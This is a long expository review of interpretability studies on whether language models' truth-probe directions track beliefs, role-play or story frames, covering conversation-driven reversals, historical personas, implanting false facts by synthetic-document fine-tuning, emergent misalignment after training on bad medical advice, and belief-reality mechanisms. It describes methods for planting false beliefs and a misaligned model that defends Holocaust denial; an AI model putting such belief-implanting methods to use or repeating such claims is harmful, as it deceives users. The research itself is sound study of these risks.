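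The researchers found a similar reversal when they had the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of using somebody else's script, keeping the user's messages as close to the original as they could. They also tried the label-free method of Burns and colleagues, keeping the 70 of 100 runs that classified at least 90% of general questions correctly without a conversation. After a conversation, the directions from these runs often did no better than chance on the topic questions, and many also failed on general questions.

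### Arguing both sides

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few exchanges, the margin on consciousness questions swung back and forth depending on which side the model was speaking for.

A change of role can also partly undo the effect of a long conversation. Lampinen and colleagues added one exchange to the end of the chakras script. In it, the user says that the conversation was an evaluation and asks the model to report anything problematic in its replies, and the model criticizes what it said earlier. The margin on chakras questions moved substantially back towards the right answers but did not become reliably positive. The margin on general questions unexpectedly shrank, but the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

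### Stories that are plainly stories

The researchers also tested two conversations, both written by Google's Gemini 2.5, in which the user asks for a science-fiction story and the model supplies one. The first story describes a civilization that lives inside the sun without anyone on Earth knowing. It barely changed the margin on related questions. In the second story, a language model with the same name as the one being tested becomes conscious. This story changed the margin somewhat more, but much less than the conversation about consciousness did.

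The second story, about a conscious model, is the better comparison with the consciousness conversation. Gemma presumably starts out very sure that nobody lives inside the sun, so that belief would be hard for the first story to change. The second story and the conversation share a subject, and in both the claims appear in the model's own messages, but in the story they are about a character, while in the conversation the assistant makes them about itself.

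Gemma's truth scores seem to keep labelled fiction separate from facts, but not when the model is playing a role. Nichols and Stich's theory gives no reason to expect this difference in people, because it requires quarantine for both stories and enacted roles. A direction that meets this requirement for stories but not for roles is not a belief box, though a researcher who tested it only on stories might think it was.

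The questions, however, may not have been about the same frame. A user who asks after the story whether anything lives in the sun is most naturally asking the assistant about the real sun, while a user who asks a question after the role-played conversation is still talking to the character who believes in chakras. If the truth score tracks what is true in the frame of the question, it should stay the same after the story and reverse after the role-played conversation, as it did.

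A researcher could easily test whether the frame of the question is what matters by asking about the sun "in the story", and by asking about chakras after telling the model that the question is for Gemma and not for the character. If so, the first change should raise the score for a sun-dwelling civilization, and the second should restore the right answers about chakras. Even then, two stories and a handful of conversations are a small sample for a claim about fiction and role-play in general.

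### Model size and steering

The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that larger models adapt more readily to their context, but the smallest model may just be worse at following a long conversation. The researchers could not repeat the conversation experiments on Qwen3 14B, because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even without a conversation.

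Steering required a different direction, because an activation read after an answer can't influence that answer. The researchers therefore trained another probe on the activation just before the answer, to separate questions whose right answer is "yes" from those whose right answer is "no". Pushing along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to the chakras questions when there was no prior conversation, but more likely to answer "no" after the chakras conversation. For the consciousness questions, the push had roughly the same effect before and after the conversation.

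These results show that a steering experiment on short prompts can be a poor guide to what the same vector will do later in a conversation. A researcher who steered only on short prompts would have no reason to suspect that the direction's role could change. The results don't show whether the direction that reversed affects what the model does.

### A role or a change of mind

Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role. They rely on *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023); Shanahan co-wrote both papers. On this account, a model continues a dialogue as the character established so far would continue it, and each exchange can change the character. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improvising performer who hasn't settled on a part in advance. In a game of 20 questions, for example, the model may not have picked an object. If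 the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

They go further and say it is role-play "all the way down", with no beliefs behind the characters. This is more radical than pretence as Nichols and Stich understand it, because a pretender has her own beliefs and uses them to decide how to act. Gemma's stable answers about science could reflect a performer's beliefs, or just facts that all these characters happen to accept.

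The role-play account fits the argument between the two copies well, since the scores followed the side the model was speaking for. It also explains why replayed scripts worked, if all that matters is which character the text establishes. But in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, prompts to speak as a historical figure barely moved truth scores, so role-play alone doesn't fully explain what happened in these conversations.

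Alternatively, the conversation may have in some sense persuaded the model. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found large changes in the stated views of models that had not been given a persona. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5's stated position had changed in 54.7% of cases, and its choice of action in 40.6%. When another model tried to persuade it by presenting information, the figures were 72.7% and 43.3%. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its political positions after reading texts.

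Geng and colleagues told each model to defend a side in the debates, so some of the change could come from models staying in that role afterward. The results for persuasion and reading are harder to explain that way. But they measured only answers and actions, on questions that often have no agreed answer, so their results don't show whether a truth score would have changed.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) suggests a way to combine the two descriptions. It treats examples in a prompt and steering as two ways to change the model's "belief" about which underlying concept applies. In Llama 3.1 8B, behaviour follows an S-shaped curve in N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples and α is a constant fitted to the data. Steering shifts this curve. On this view, a conversation could give a model evidence about which character to play.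 The model could believe that the conversation calls for a mystic without believing in chakras itself.

### Telling them apart

To be persuaded, a model needs reasons, or at least somebody's testimony, but it can play a role just by speaking in character. The replayed conversations probably contain both persuasion and role-play. A researcher could separate the two by writing new scripts, and the table shows what should happen to the truth score of a false claim about chakras.

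| Script | If the score follows a role | If the model is persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| The user argues for the claim and the assistant takes no position | Little change | Rises |
| The assistant asserts the claim in character and nobody argues for it | Rises | Little change |
| The user argues for the claim and the assistant comes to assert it | Rises | Rises |

A second test, as with suppositions, is to see what remains after the role ends. The prompt should end the role without criticizing what the character said. The evaluation exchange in the chakras conversation can't serve as this test, because it changed the model's role and told it that its earlier claims were misleading. That criticism might change the mind of someone who had really come to believe in chakras.

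Asking the model for its honest opinion also may not settle what it believes. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) pressed models to accept a false correction, then questioned them again in the same conversation. One DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters gave the right answer in all 62 cases, so it had apparently only gone along with the user. Llama 3.2 3B gave the right answer in 24 of 300. In a smaller controlled test, they told Llama to answer from its own knowledge and ignore earlier claims. It was right in 16 of 46 cases with the full conversation and 42 of 46 when they replaced the conversation with a neutral exchange. But when the five models in this test didn't give the right answer, they more often hedged or refused than repeated the false claim, so a model that fails to return to the truth hasn't necessarily been persuaded of the falsehood.

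Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured how deeply a model believes a claim by whether it uses the claim in related tasks, whether it keeps the claim when challenged, and whether its activations resemble those for genuine knowledge. When they put a false fact in a persuasive prompt, Llama 3.3 70B used it in practical tasks and in estimates several steps removed from it. But the model often gave the fact up when told to reason from first principles or when another model argued against it. As we would expect under the single-code hypothesis, then, using a claim in further reasoning is not a sign that a model is persuaded. Whether the model keeps the claim when challenged is more informative.

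A model that is only pretending to believe something may keep pretending when challenged. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* describes a test in which a prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that honey spoils quickly. The model scored 100% on four standard measures of belief, and close to that under two further stress tests. The author then tried the dangerous claim that bleach is a good sports drink, hoping that a model would stop pretending if a user was about to get hurt. The pretending model still went along with the claim about 20% of the time. A model fine-tuned on documents asserting the claim went along with it even less often, so the test may be too hard for real beliefs to pass.

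A way to read the activations without relying on a truth direction would help show whether a conversation has persuaded a model. Sutradhar and Roger used a tool called the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make the model more likely to produce. When a prompt to the original Qwen3-8B stated a false claim, the lens showed words such as "false" and "wrong" much more than it did without the claim, even while the model was processing text that treated the claim as true. If the lens showed the same words while Gemma praised the power of chakras, it would be hard to argue that the conversation had persuaded Gemma.

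## Models trained or told to speak as historical figures

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* uses historical figures to test whether taking on a role changes a model's truth scores. Historians know roughly what people believed in each figure's day, which makes it easier to say in advance which false claims the figure should accept. That is hard to do for a character who takes shape during a conversation, because the character may have no settled opinions.

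### Old mistakes and other falsehoods

In 1882 most physicists thought that light travels through an invisible medium, the luminiferous aether. No such medium exists, so a model presumably rejects this claim, but it should accept the claim when speaking as Charles Darwin. The researchers compared beliefs of the era like this one with false claims on similar topics that Darwin too would have rejected (to invent an example, that barnacles are plants). Both kinds of claim are false, so they differ mainly in whether Darwin would have accepted them.

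If the truth score tracks what the model believes, and the model is only playing Darwin, scores shouldn't change much for either false beliefs common in Darwin's time or other falsehoods. If it tracks what is true in the current frame, here Darwin's point of view, scores for the false beliefs of his time should rise to about the same level as those for ordinary truths, while scores for other falsehoods stay low.

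The researchers used 15 personas. Ten were real people, from Herodotus to Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as an Athenian chronicler and a Victorian spiritualist. Another language model wrote 120 claims of each kind for each persona. Most experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers repeated the main ones on Qwen 3 8B.

They produced the personas in four ways:

- A prompt described the person's identity, period, way of speaking and limits of knowledge.
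- Up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life appeared in the prompt, without naming the person.
- Fine-tuning (further training) used 300 answers written in character.
- Character training started from a short description of the person's voice and outlook. It taught the model to prefer answers that fit the description to its own out-of-character answers, and then trained it on self-descriptions written in character.

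The prompted Llama answered every question about its identity in character, and the fine-tuned one did so 98% of the time. With the biographical examples, the rate was only about 50%, though it was much higher for famous people than for obscure ones.

For comparison, the researchers studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. After they trained Llama on bad medical advice, about 6% of its answers to unrelated open-ended questions were misaligned, up from none. They then scored 13 kinds of false claims, including "historical evil", which covers denying atrocities such as the Holocaust and praising the people responsible.

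### How far the scores moved

Training can shift all of a model's scores or rotate its truth direction, so the researchers trained a new probe for each model whose weights they had changed. They then put the scores on a common scale:

calibrated score = (s − F) / (T − F)

Here s is a claim's raw score, F is the average raw score of false statements and T is the average raw score of true ones. The rescaled score is therefore 0 for the average false statement and 1 for the average true one. If F is −3 and T is 2, a claim whose raw score rises from −3 to −2 moves up by 0.2 on the new scale.

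The table gives the results for Llama. The last two columns come from tests of the model's answers.

| Training | Movement of truth score | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in further reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a persona | 0.05 (era beliefs) | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.124 (era beliefs) | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 (historical evil) | 56% | 82% |

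Fine-tuning made the model imitate Darwin convincingly but hardly raised its truth-probe scores for era beliefs. These are claims that were accepted at the time but are now known to be false, such as the existence of the aether. They averaged 0.43 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.86 for claims that were accepted then and are still true. They must have started at about 0.38, well above the average falsehood, perhaps because so many old texts state them as fact. That would fit the worry that truth probes partly detect what people commonly say.

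The figure for character training measures how much further the era beliefs rose than the matched falsehoods at layer 30, which is not quite what the other two figures measure. At layer 56, which the researchers used for the misaligned model, this difference was 0.20 for character training and close to zero for ordinary fine-tuning. Character training therefore did more, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the probe. The original model's probe gave only 0.04 at layer 56, and the same probe with new reference points for 0 and 1 gave 0.39.

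A retrained probe might also have learned to recognise old-fashioned claims. To check, the researchers removed the direction that best separated era beliefs from the matched falsehoods. About 61% of the effect remained in Llama and 78% in Qwen. This suggests that the probe wasn't only recognising old-fashioned claims, and is better evidence for that than the near right angle between the removed direction and the truth direction.

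A frame marker should also give low scores to truths the persona would have rejected, such as the germ theory of disease for someone who lived before the 1850s. Prompts, examples and fine-tuning did not significantly lower these scores. After character training, the scores fell relative to those of truths the persona would have accepted, and Llama denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before.

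These results are evidence against the frame reading for most of the personas. The researchers presented each claim as a message from the user, but they got similar results when they put the claims in the model's own replies. This makes it less likely that the model was judging the claims from the user's point of view instead of Darwin's.

The misaligned model's scores moved mainly on particular subjects. Scores for conspiracy theories rose by 0.16, while those for simple false statements on subjects such as geography rose by only 0.01. An average of 0.28 could mean that every historical claim moved about a quarter of the way or that about a quarter of them moved all the way.

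### Era beliefs fall less than matched falsehoods

Raw scores, which are in different units from the calibrated ones, were almost all lower once a persona was in place. At layer 30, the Darwin-style prompts lowered scores by an average of 1.88 for the matched falsehoods and 1.61 for claims that were true both then and now, but only 0.91 for the era beliefs.

Truth scores fell overall with the persona, but they fell less for era beliefs, which still did not look true. This happened with all four methods, and for all 15 personas when the method was prompting or fine-tuning. The truth score is therefore slightly sensitive to the role, even when the role leaves most of the model's assessment unchanged.

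Some of the effect has little to do with the particular person. With 32 biographical examples, era beliefs in Llama fell 0.88 less than the matched falsehoods. The difference was 0.67 with examples about other historical figures and 0.33 with encyclopedia facts about subjects like Antarctica. But in Qwen, only examples about the right person produced a positive difference.

### Standing by a claim

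To test how committed the models were to a claim, the researchers wrote it into the conversation as the model's own reply, followed by the user message "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model judged whether the tested model defended the claim. In a second test, the researchers asked a question whose answer depended on the claim and checked whether the model reasoned from it.

The fine-tuned personas defended 65% of claims that were true both then and now, 14% of era beliefs and 0.5% of the matched falsehoods, so they didn't give in every time. They often withdrew an era belief while staying in character, as we would expect if the model could play Darwin without being committed to his mistakes. But a modest and careful naturalist might also respond this way on hearing that experts disagreed with him.

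The misaligned model's 56% needs more caution because it covers all 13 kinds of false claim, including harmless ones. The model also defended simple factual errors at high rates, although their truth scores had barely changed. It defended only 35% of truths, a lower rate than for falsehoods. The test may have measured a general reluctance to back down from certain statements, regardless of what the model represents as true.

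The fine-tuned personas were more likely to defend claims with higher truth scores. The rate rose from about 7% for claims one standard deviation below the average score to 27% for claims one standard deviation above it. There was no such relationship within the misaligned model's categories. The truth score and resistance to challenge are therefore loosely connected at best.

### Implanting facts with documents

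These tests of belief depth were adapted from work by Slocum and colleagues, who had tried to give models false beliefs without giving them a role. Their main method was synthetic document fine-tuning. For each false fact, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also tried persuasive prompts and a technique that edits facts stored in the model's weights.

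They judged how deeply a model believed a claim by whether it used the claim in related tasks, kept it when challenged and represented it like genuine knowledge. For example, a model that had learned to bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write software for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. In one challenge, the model had to criticise a text that contained the claim.

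The direct edits did poorly throughout. Models used most of the claims from documents in other tasks, as they did with prompted claims, but they also usually maintained the claims from documents under scrutiny. More reasoning made little difference to these claims. When Qwen3 32B reasoned for longer, it reversed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

A standard truth probe did not reveal this difference in depth. For most of the facts, prompts and training documents both led the probe to classify the false version as true and the correct version as false. A claim can therefore get a high truth score even if the model will soon abandon it. When the researchers told the model to scrutinise its beliefs, the scores fell further for prompted claims than for trained ones, so the score seems to track what the model accepts at the moment.

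Slocum and colleagues then made the test harder. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to separate falsehoods, including implanted ones, from truths. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training data.

| Kind of implanted falsehood | Example | Could the special probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Trump's April 2025 tariff plan never took effect | No |
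| Earlier event | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | In two cases out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Mostly |

Models also acted least consistently on egregious falsehoods. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The lower the probability the original model assigned to a falsehood, the harder it was to implant. This may be because new claims have to compete with everything else the model has learned about the subject.

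When the researchers broke down a special probe's direction into simpler features, one feature responded to "what if" scenarios, such as lifting an elephant with helium balloons. Implanted falsehoods may therefore resemble hypotheticals in some respects. But other features responded to things being normal, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, so the probe could have been partly detecting the style of the training material.

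### Training a model to pretend

Slocum and colleagues also told a model to *pretend* that a false fact was true. It answered ordinary questions accordingly, but often gave the fact up when told to examine its reasoning. It also gave up many of the subtler falsehoods when repeating them could hurt somebody, whereas a model trained on documents was more likely to persist. (In the test with honey described earlier, though, a model kept pretending under most kinds of pressure.)

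In another experiment, the researchers opened some training documents with a warning that the text was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. Training on these documents still implanted the facts about as well as before, except for the egregious ones. The researchers then trained a model on conversations with prompts stating that the facts were false and that it must pretend otherwise. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer accepted the facts.

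Training seems to have quarantined the claims, since the model had practised asserting them many times but didn't assert them outside the game. The researchers suggest that training changed how the model plays a role without changing its usual truthful character. The format of the training text mattered, however, because an instruction to pretend didn't completely prevent implantation when the text consisted of documents.

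Sutradhar and Roger tried to get a model to treat false facts as its own knowledge rather than pretend they were true. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in a special tag before each document, and then put new false facts in the tag. On simple questions, the model used the new fact as its own knowledge, without citing the tag, in 9% of answers before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000.

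The trained Qwen3 8B also showed no more internal signs of "false" or "wrong" when using a tagged falsehood than when recalling a truth. When challenged repeatedly, it abandoned the falsehood more often than a model trained on documents about that one fact. Further training that penalised any mention of the tag made its answers more like that model's, but Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this might only have taught it not to mention the source of the claim.

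### Where pretence ends

Training a model to speak as a historical figure changes its truth scores for beliefs from that figure's era. The trained model also usually stands by those beliefs and reasons from them, so it is not obvious why this should count as pretence rather than belief.

On Nichols and Stich's theory, reasoning from a claim is not a sign of believing it. Defending the aether is not a sign of believing in it either, since a good actor playing a stubborn Victorian would also defend it. The actor counts as pretending because their real belief, that there is no aether, still functions as a belief, for instance by guiding what the actor says and does after the play ends.

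The prompted and fine-tuned personas fit this description fairly well, because the models kept representing modern truths as true and readily gave up the old mistakes. Character training is a less clear case, because it weakened the model's representation of modern truths as true. If nothing in the model still functioned as the belief that there is no aether, the model would share Darwin's opinion rather than pretend to. The experiments can't settle whether this happened, because the tests of the model's answers kept the persona's prompt in place. A researcher would have to remove the prompt and see which physics the model used.

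The model with the tag doesn't fit the theory neatly. Training did not make it accept the false facts when the tag was absent, so in one sense they were quarantined. But people who pretend something is true still believe it is false, and the readings showed no sign of such a belief while the tag was present. If the readings are right, the model may have been swapping one set of beliefs for another, which people can't normally do by reading a label.

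Under a theory based on regulation for truth, such as Velleman's, whether a model believes a claim depends instead on why it continues to accept the claim. Character training rewards a model for sounding like Darwin, whether or not what it says is true. On this view, the resulting state could have all the effects of a belief without being one.

Implanted facts have a better case for counting as beliefs, because the model learns them from testimony in documents, as it learns most of what it knows. But its acceptance of them was poorly regulated for truth: it learned plausible falsehoods even from documents labelled as false, and it made no difference whether the people and institutions in the documents were well known, made up or missing. The implanted claims did respond to evidence later, when a simulated web search contradicted them. However, false search results swayed the original model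 just as easily, so this showed sensitivity to authoritative text more than to truth. Shah and Velleman's weak standard might still count these claims as beliefs, as it does the father's belief in his son's innocence.

The challenge test also means different things under the two theories. Disagreement from many experts is weak evidence against a claim, and a well-regulated believer should sometimes give way to it. Defending a claim at all costs is therefore a doubtful sign of belief. The misaligned model is an extreme case, because bad medical advice is no reason to doubt the Holocaust. Under the box theory, the model's denials could still be beliefs if they guided what it did without any instruction to play a part. But researchers would first have to rule out that training had made the model play a villain by default.

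To find out which kind of regulation a Darwin persona has, a researcher could give the model one of two reports. The first describes an experiment showing that light needs no medium. The second describes a newly discovered letter in which Darwin says he never accepted the aether. The letter is not evidence about light, so a model that believes in the aether should keep the belief after reading it, while a model that is being faithful to Darwin should drop the claim. The experiment alone would not distinguish the two, because a model faithfully imitating a scientist would also drop the claim when a scientist would.

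## Paintings, hypotheticals and other people's beliefs in one prompt

A model speaking as Darwin has to maintain one point of view, but a prompt can also contain two that conflict, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A capable language model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red", so it must keep both colours available and pick the right one. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for the parts of the computation that keep and select these values. Their companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), extends the search to paintings, dreams, hypotheticals and other frames.

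### Earlier work on characters' beliefs

Researchers first looked for characters' beliefs with probes. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral 7B short stories. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, a coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The probes read the model's attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. Probes on many heads could predict what was really in the pitcher, and probes on a few heads in the middle layers could also predict what Noor thought was in it, with over 80% accuracy.

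Zhu and colleagues then steered the model towards claims that Noor would accept and an all-knowing reader would reject. Its accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on stories where Noor missed the swap, and fell from 95% to 85% on stories where she saw it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models represent the all-knowing reader's view fairly stably, but their representations of other people's beliefs shift with irrelevant changes in wording. Zhu and colleagues treated the reader's view as the model's own belief. This is questionable, because the reader's view is only what is true in the story.

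*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains how a model answers questions about what a character believes. In one story, Bob fills a jar with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the prompt asks what Carla believes the cup contains. Llama 3 70B seems to tag each character, object and drink as first or second. When it reaches the question, it first retrieves the tag of the right drink, then the drink itself.

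They tested this by copying activations from a second story, in which Carla and the cup came first and the cup held tea. Copying the last token's activation after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea". Copying it from layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong in both stories but was the first drink in the original. Those layers must therefore have carried a reference to the first drink, not the word "tea".

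### Swapping a slice of an activation

Steele and colleagues copy only a small slice of each activation. Let h be the activation as the model processes a prompt in which Anna believes the cup is blue, and d the activation at the same point in a prompt where she believes it is red. For a direction v of length 1, the swap replaces h with

h + ((d − h)·v)v

In two dimensions, if h = (3, 2), d = (1, 5) and v = (1, 0), the result is (1, 2). The position along v comes from the second prompt, and the rest of h stays the same. A larger slice uses several directions at right angles to each other, often eight in these papers. If the model's answer changes from "blue" to "red", the slice controls the answer.

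The directions come from distributed alignment search, a method introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The method adjusts the directions until the swap changes the answer as reliably as possible, without changing the model's weights. Steele and colleagues then test the slice on new prompts.

A search like this can succeed for the wrong reasons. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. Steele and colleagues avoid this problem by using only straight directions, but *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how, even then, a swap can change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

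Swapping random slices of the same size shows how much a swap achieves without any training. These swaps did almost nothing in the belief experiments, but in a test on paintings with Qwen2.5 3B, a single random direction changed the answer 58% of the time, so only the excess over 58% counts. One learned direction changed the answer 88% of the time, and four changed it 100% of the time. The difference of averages, which had steered "TRUE" and "FALSE" verdicts so well for Marks and Tegmark, got 58%, no better than a random direction. Failing to steer a model with that method is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

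### One slot for both colours

Steele and colleagues trained a slice at the token that carries the colour, so that swapping it changed the answer about Anna's belief. They then tested the same slice on the question about reality. They also did the reverse, training a slice on the reality question and testing it on the belief question. The last column of the table gives the share of a slice's effect that carried over to the other question.

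| Model | Correct about belief | Correct about reality | Effect carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 98% | 100% | 95% |
| Mistral 7B | 96% | 97% | 89% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 90% | 97% | 87% |

The paper summarizes the transfer as 89–95%. OLMo-2 is lower, averaging 89% from belief to reality and 85% from reality to belief. Materials worked as well as colours, with 94% transfer in the Qwen model. The models therefore seem to hold the value in the same "slot" whether it is what Anna believes or what is true.

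The slot also doesn't depend much on whether the prompt states Anna's belief or the model has to infer it. In some prompts, Anna sees only one of two people paint the cup, and the model has to work out what colour she thinks it is. In models without instruction training, slices trained on stated beliefs kept most of their effect on inferred ones, and vice versa.

The token that carries the colour contains information about the frame. In an instruction-trained Qwen model, a linear probe on that token classified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the clause about belief or the one about reality. But the slice of the token's representation that controls the answer works for both questions, so it doesn't separate them.

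### A signal at the question

The separation shows up at the end of the question. The models usually complete "The cup is" with the real colour, red. Steele and colleagues took a slice from a different prompt, about somebody's belief that a different object was, say, green, and put it into this unfinished sentence. The model then answered "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be, whereas it should have answered "green" if the slice carried a colour. A slice from a statement about reality likewise changed an answer about Anna's belief to the real colour. Both swaps worked every time in all three model families, and never brought in the other object's colour.

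The signals for belief and reality are also separate, rather than two ends of a single scale. Using one in place of the other produced at most 28% of the normal effect, and usually much less.

Removing a signal from an otherwise untouched run tests whether the model normally uses it. Removing the belief signal cut OLMo-2's accuracy about Anna's belief from 96% to zero, and removing the reality signal cut its accuracy about the real cup from 100% to 2%. Removing a random slice changed almost nothing. These results largely answer the worry that the signals act through pathways the model doesn't normally use. In one control, adding the belief signal to a question that was already about belief should have made no difference, but in Qwen it sometimes disrupted the answer. Steele and colleagues attribute this to the swapped activations being slightly unnatural.

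### From beliefs to paintings

Formal semantics, which uses logic to study meaning, treats beliefs, hypotheticals, pictures and the past differently because they support different inferences. Belief is often considered the most distinctive. For example, Anna can believe that Mark Twain was a novelist without believing that Samuel Clemens was, even though they were the same man. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier instead proposed that people handle all four with one operation, in which they set up a "mental space" and assign values to things inside it.

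Steele and colleagues tested which idea fits language models better. They wrote prompts for nine kinds of frame, including "In the painting, the cup is green", "If things were different, the cup would be green" and "Yesterday, the cup was green". They trained a slice on one kind of frame, applied it unchanged to others, and calculated

transfer index = (effect on the other frame − effect of a random slice) / (effect on its own frame − effect of a random slice)

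For example, if a slice changes 100% of answers for its own frame and 83% for another, and a random slice changes 37%, the index is (83 − 37)/(100 − 37), or about 0.73. That was the average for Qwen2.5 3B. Pythia 2.8B averaged 0.89 and Falcon3 3B averaged 0.71. Steele and colleagues had decided in advance to count an index of at least 0.7 as a shared mechanism. Falcon3 only just reached that threshold, and at least one of its three runs fell below it.

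Belief did not stand out as a special case. Slices transferred slightly better between beliefs and hypotheticals or possibilities than between other frames of different types, and paintings differed most from the rest. But these prompts don't include substitutions like the one about Mark Twain, so a model could still treat belief differently where the logic requires it.

What the slices share is less certain. The training rewards a slice for producing the value from the other prompt, so a slice could also transfer because it carries the colour. For paintings, Steele and colleagues mostly ruled this out by using a different colour in the other prompt. That colour appeared in at most 13% of answers. Repeating this test for every pair of frames would show how much of the transfer comes from the frame. The shared signal might also mean only "not reality". Steele and colleagues leave open whether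 the signals for two frames other than reality can be told apart in general.

A later study, *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026), found something like a "not reality" signal in Qwen2.5 14B. It compared three kinds of outdated record: the belief of somebody who hadn't seen a food truck move, a photograph taken before it moved, and a copied Python list, which keeps its old values when the original list changes. Much the same attention heads responded to all three. Steering those heads with a direction from the photograph stories changed answers about beliefs slightly more than a direction from the belief stories did, and one from Python had about three quarters of the effect. The human brain seems to differ, since one region responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Sahin and colleagues warn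 that their signal need not be the same as a truth direction.

Models can sometimes choose between two frames that are both unreal. In prompts about what Alice used to believe and what she believes now, the two beliefs shared the slot but had separate signals, with no transfer between them. This is hard to explain if every signal just means "not reality", though the training searches for whatever distinguishes the two frames it is given. Possibility was an exception, because when a prompt said that somebody *might* believe the cup was one colour and did believe it was another, models often gave the second colour for both.

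The tests of transfer between frames used models with about 3 billion parameters, a few sentence templates and mostly colour words. In the first paper, a model of that size couldn't reliably answer both questions about Anna's cup, so results from it are weak evidence for claims about belief. Much larger models get such questions right, but Steele and colleagues had no access to the largest ones' activations.

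### Saying a colour and reasoning from it

A belief should affect both what a person says and what they infer. Steele and colleagues gave models a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. They trained one slice to change the colour the model reported and another to change who it said should get the object. The table shows how often each answer changed.

| Model | Slice trained to change | Reported colour changed | Recipient changed |
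|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Reported colour | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Recipient | 32% | 100% |
| Falcon3 3B | Reported colour | 100% | 49% |
| Falcon3 3B | Recipient | 29% | 100% |

With the first slice, Qwen could call a blue cup red and still send it to Anna. The separation was less clean in Falcon3, and Pythia couldn't apply the rule at all. Steele and colleagues suggest that the model may store only one colour and read it through different features for different purposes. They tested only one rule, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a direction that changes a model's verdict on a claim also changes what the model infers from that claim.

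### Comparison with the theories of pretence

The shared slot resembles the single code, in which beliefs and imaginings have the same format. The signal at the question is closer to Leslie's marking of representations than to keeping them in two stores. But Leslie's mark belongs to the representation, whereas the decisive signal here appears only when the prompt asks for an answer. Nichols and Stich could accept this too, because one slot with several signals could still give the states in each of their boxes different causes and effects.

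The more serious difficulty is that Anna's belief isn't the model's attitude. A reader of the prompt may believe *that Anna believes the cup is blue*, just as a child can believe that her mother is pretending. The prompt describes the painting and the hypothetical in the same way, so a reader could take the same attitude to every sentence and still answer every question correctly. The experiments are evidence of how models keep track of described frames, but only indirect evidence of how they might separate believing from supposing. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether anything they found meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief.

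### Whether "reality" is one more frame

"In reality the cup is red" is also a line in the prompt, and since the cup doesn't exist, the model has no other source for its colour. The reality signal could therefore mark what the text presents as real, rather than what the model believes about the world.

Facts learned in training make a better test. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that ran such an experiment on Pythia 1B. Each prompt said that someone held a false belief, such as James believing that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, and asked either what that person believed or what was true. Switching off one attention head cut accuracy about the person's belief from 86% to 34%. Switching off three others cut accuracy about the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy about the belief to 100%. So a similar separation exists when "reality"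 means what the model learned in training, although nobody has shown that it uses the same signals as the cup prompts.

The two kinds of reality can also conflict. Suppose a prompt reads, "In reality, Paris is in England. Anna believes that Paris is in Spain." Paris is then in Spain according to Anna, in England according to the prompt's stated reality and in France according to what the model has stored. If Steele's reality signal produced "England", it would be one more frame marker, since a marker of what the model believes should go with "France".

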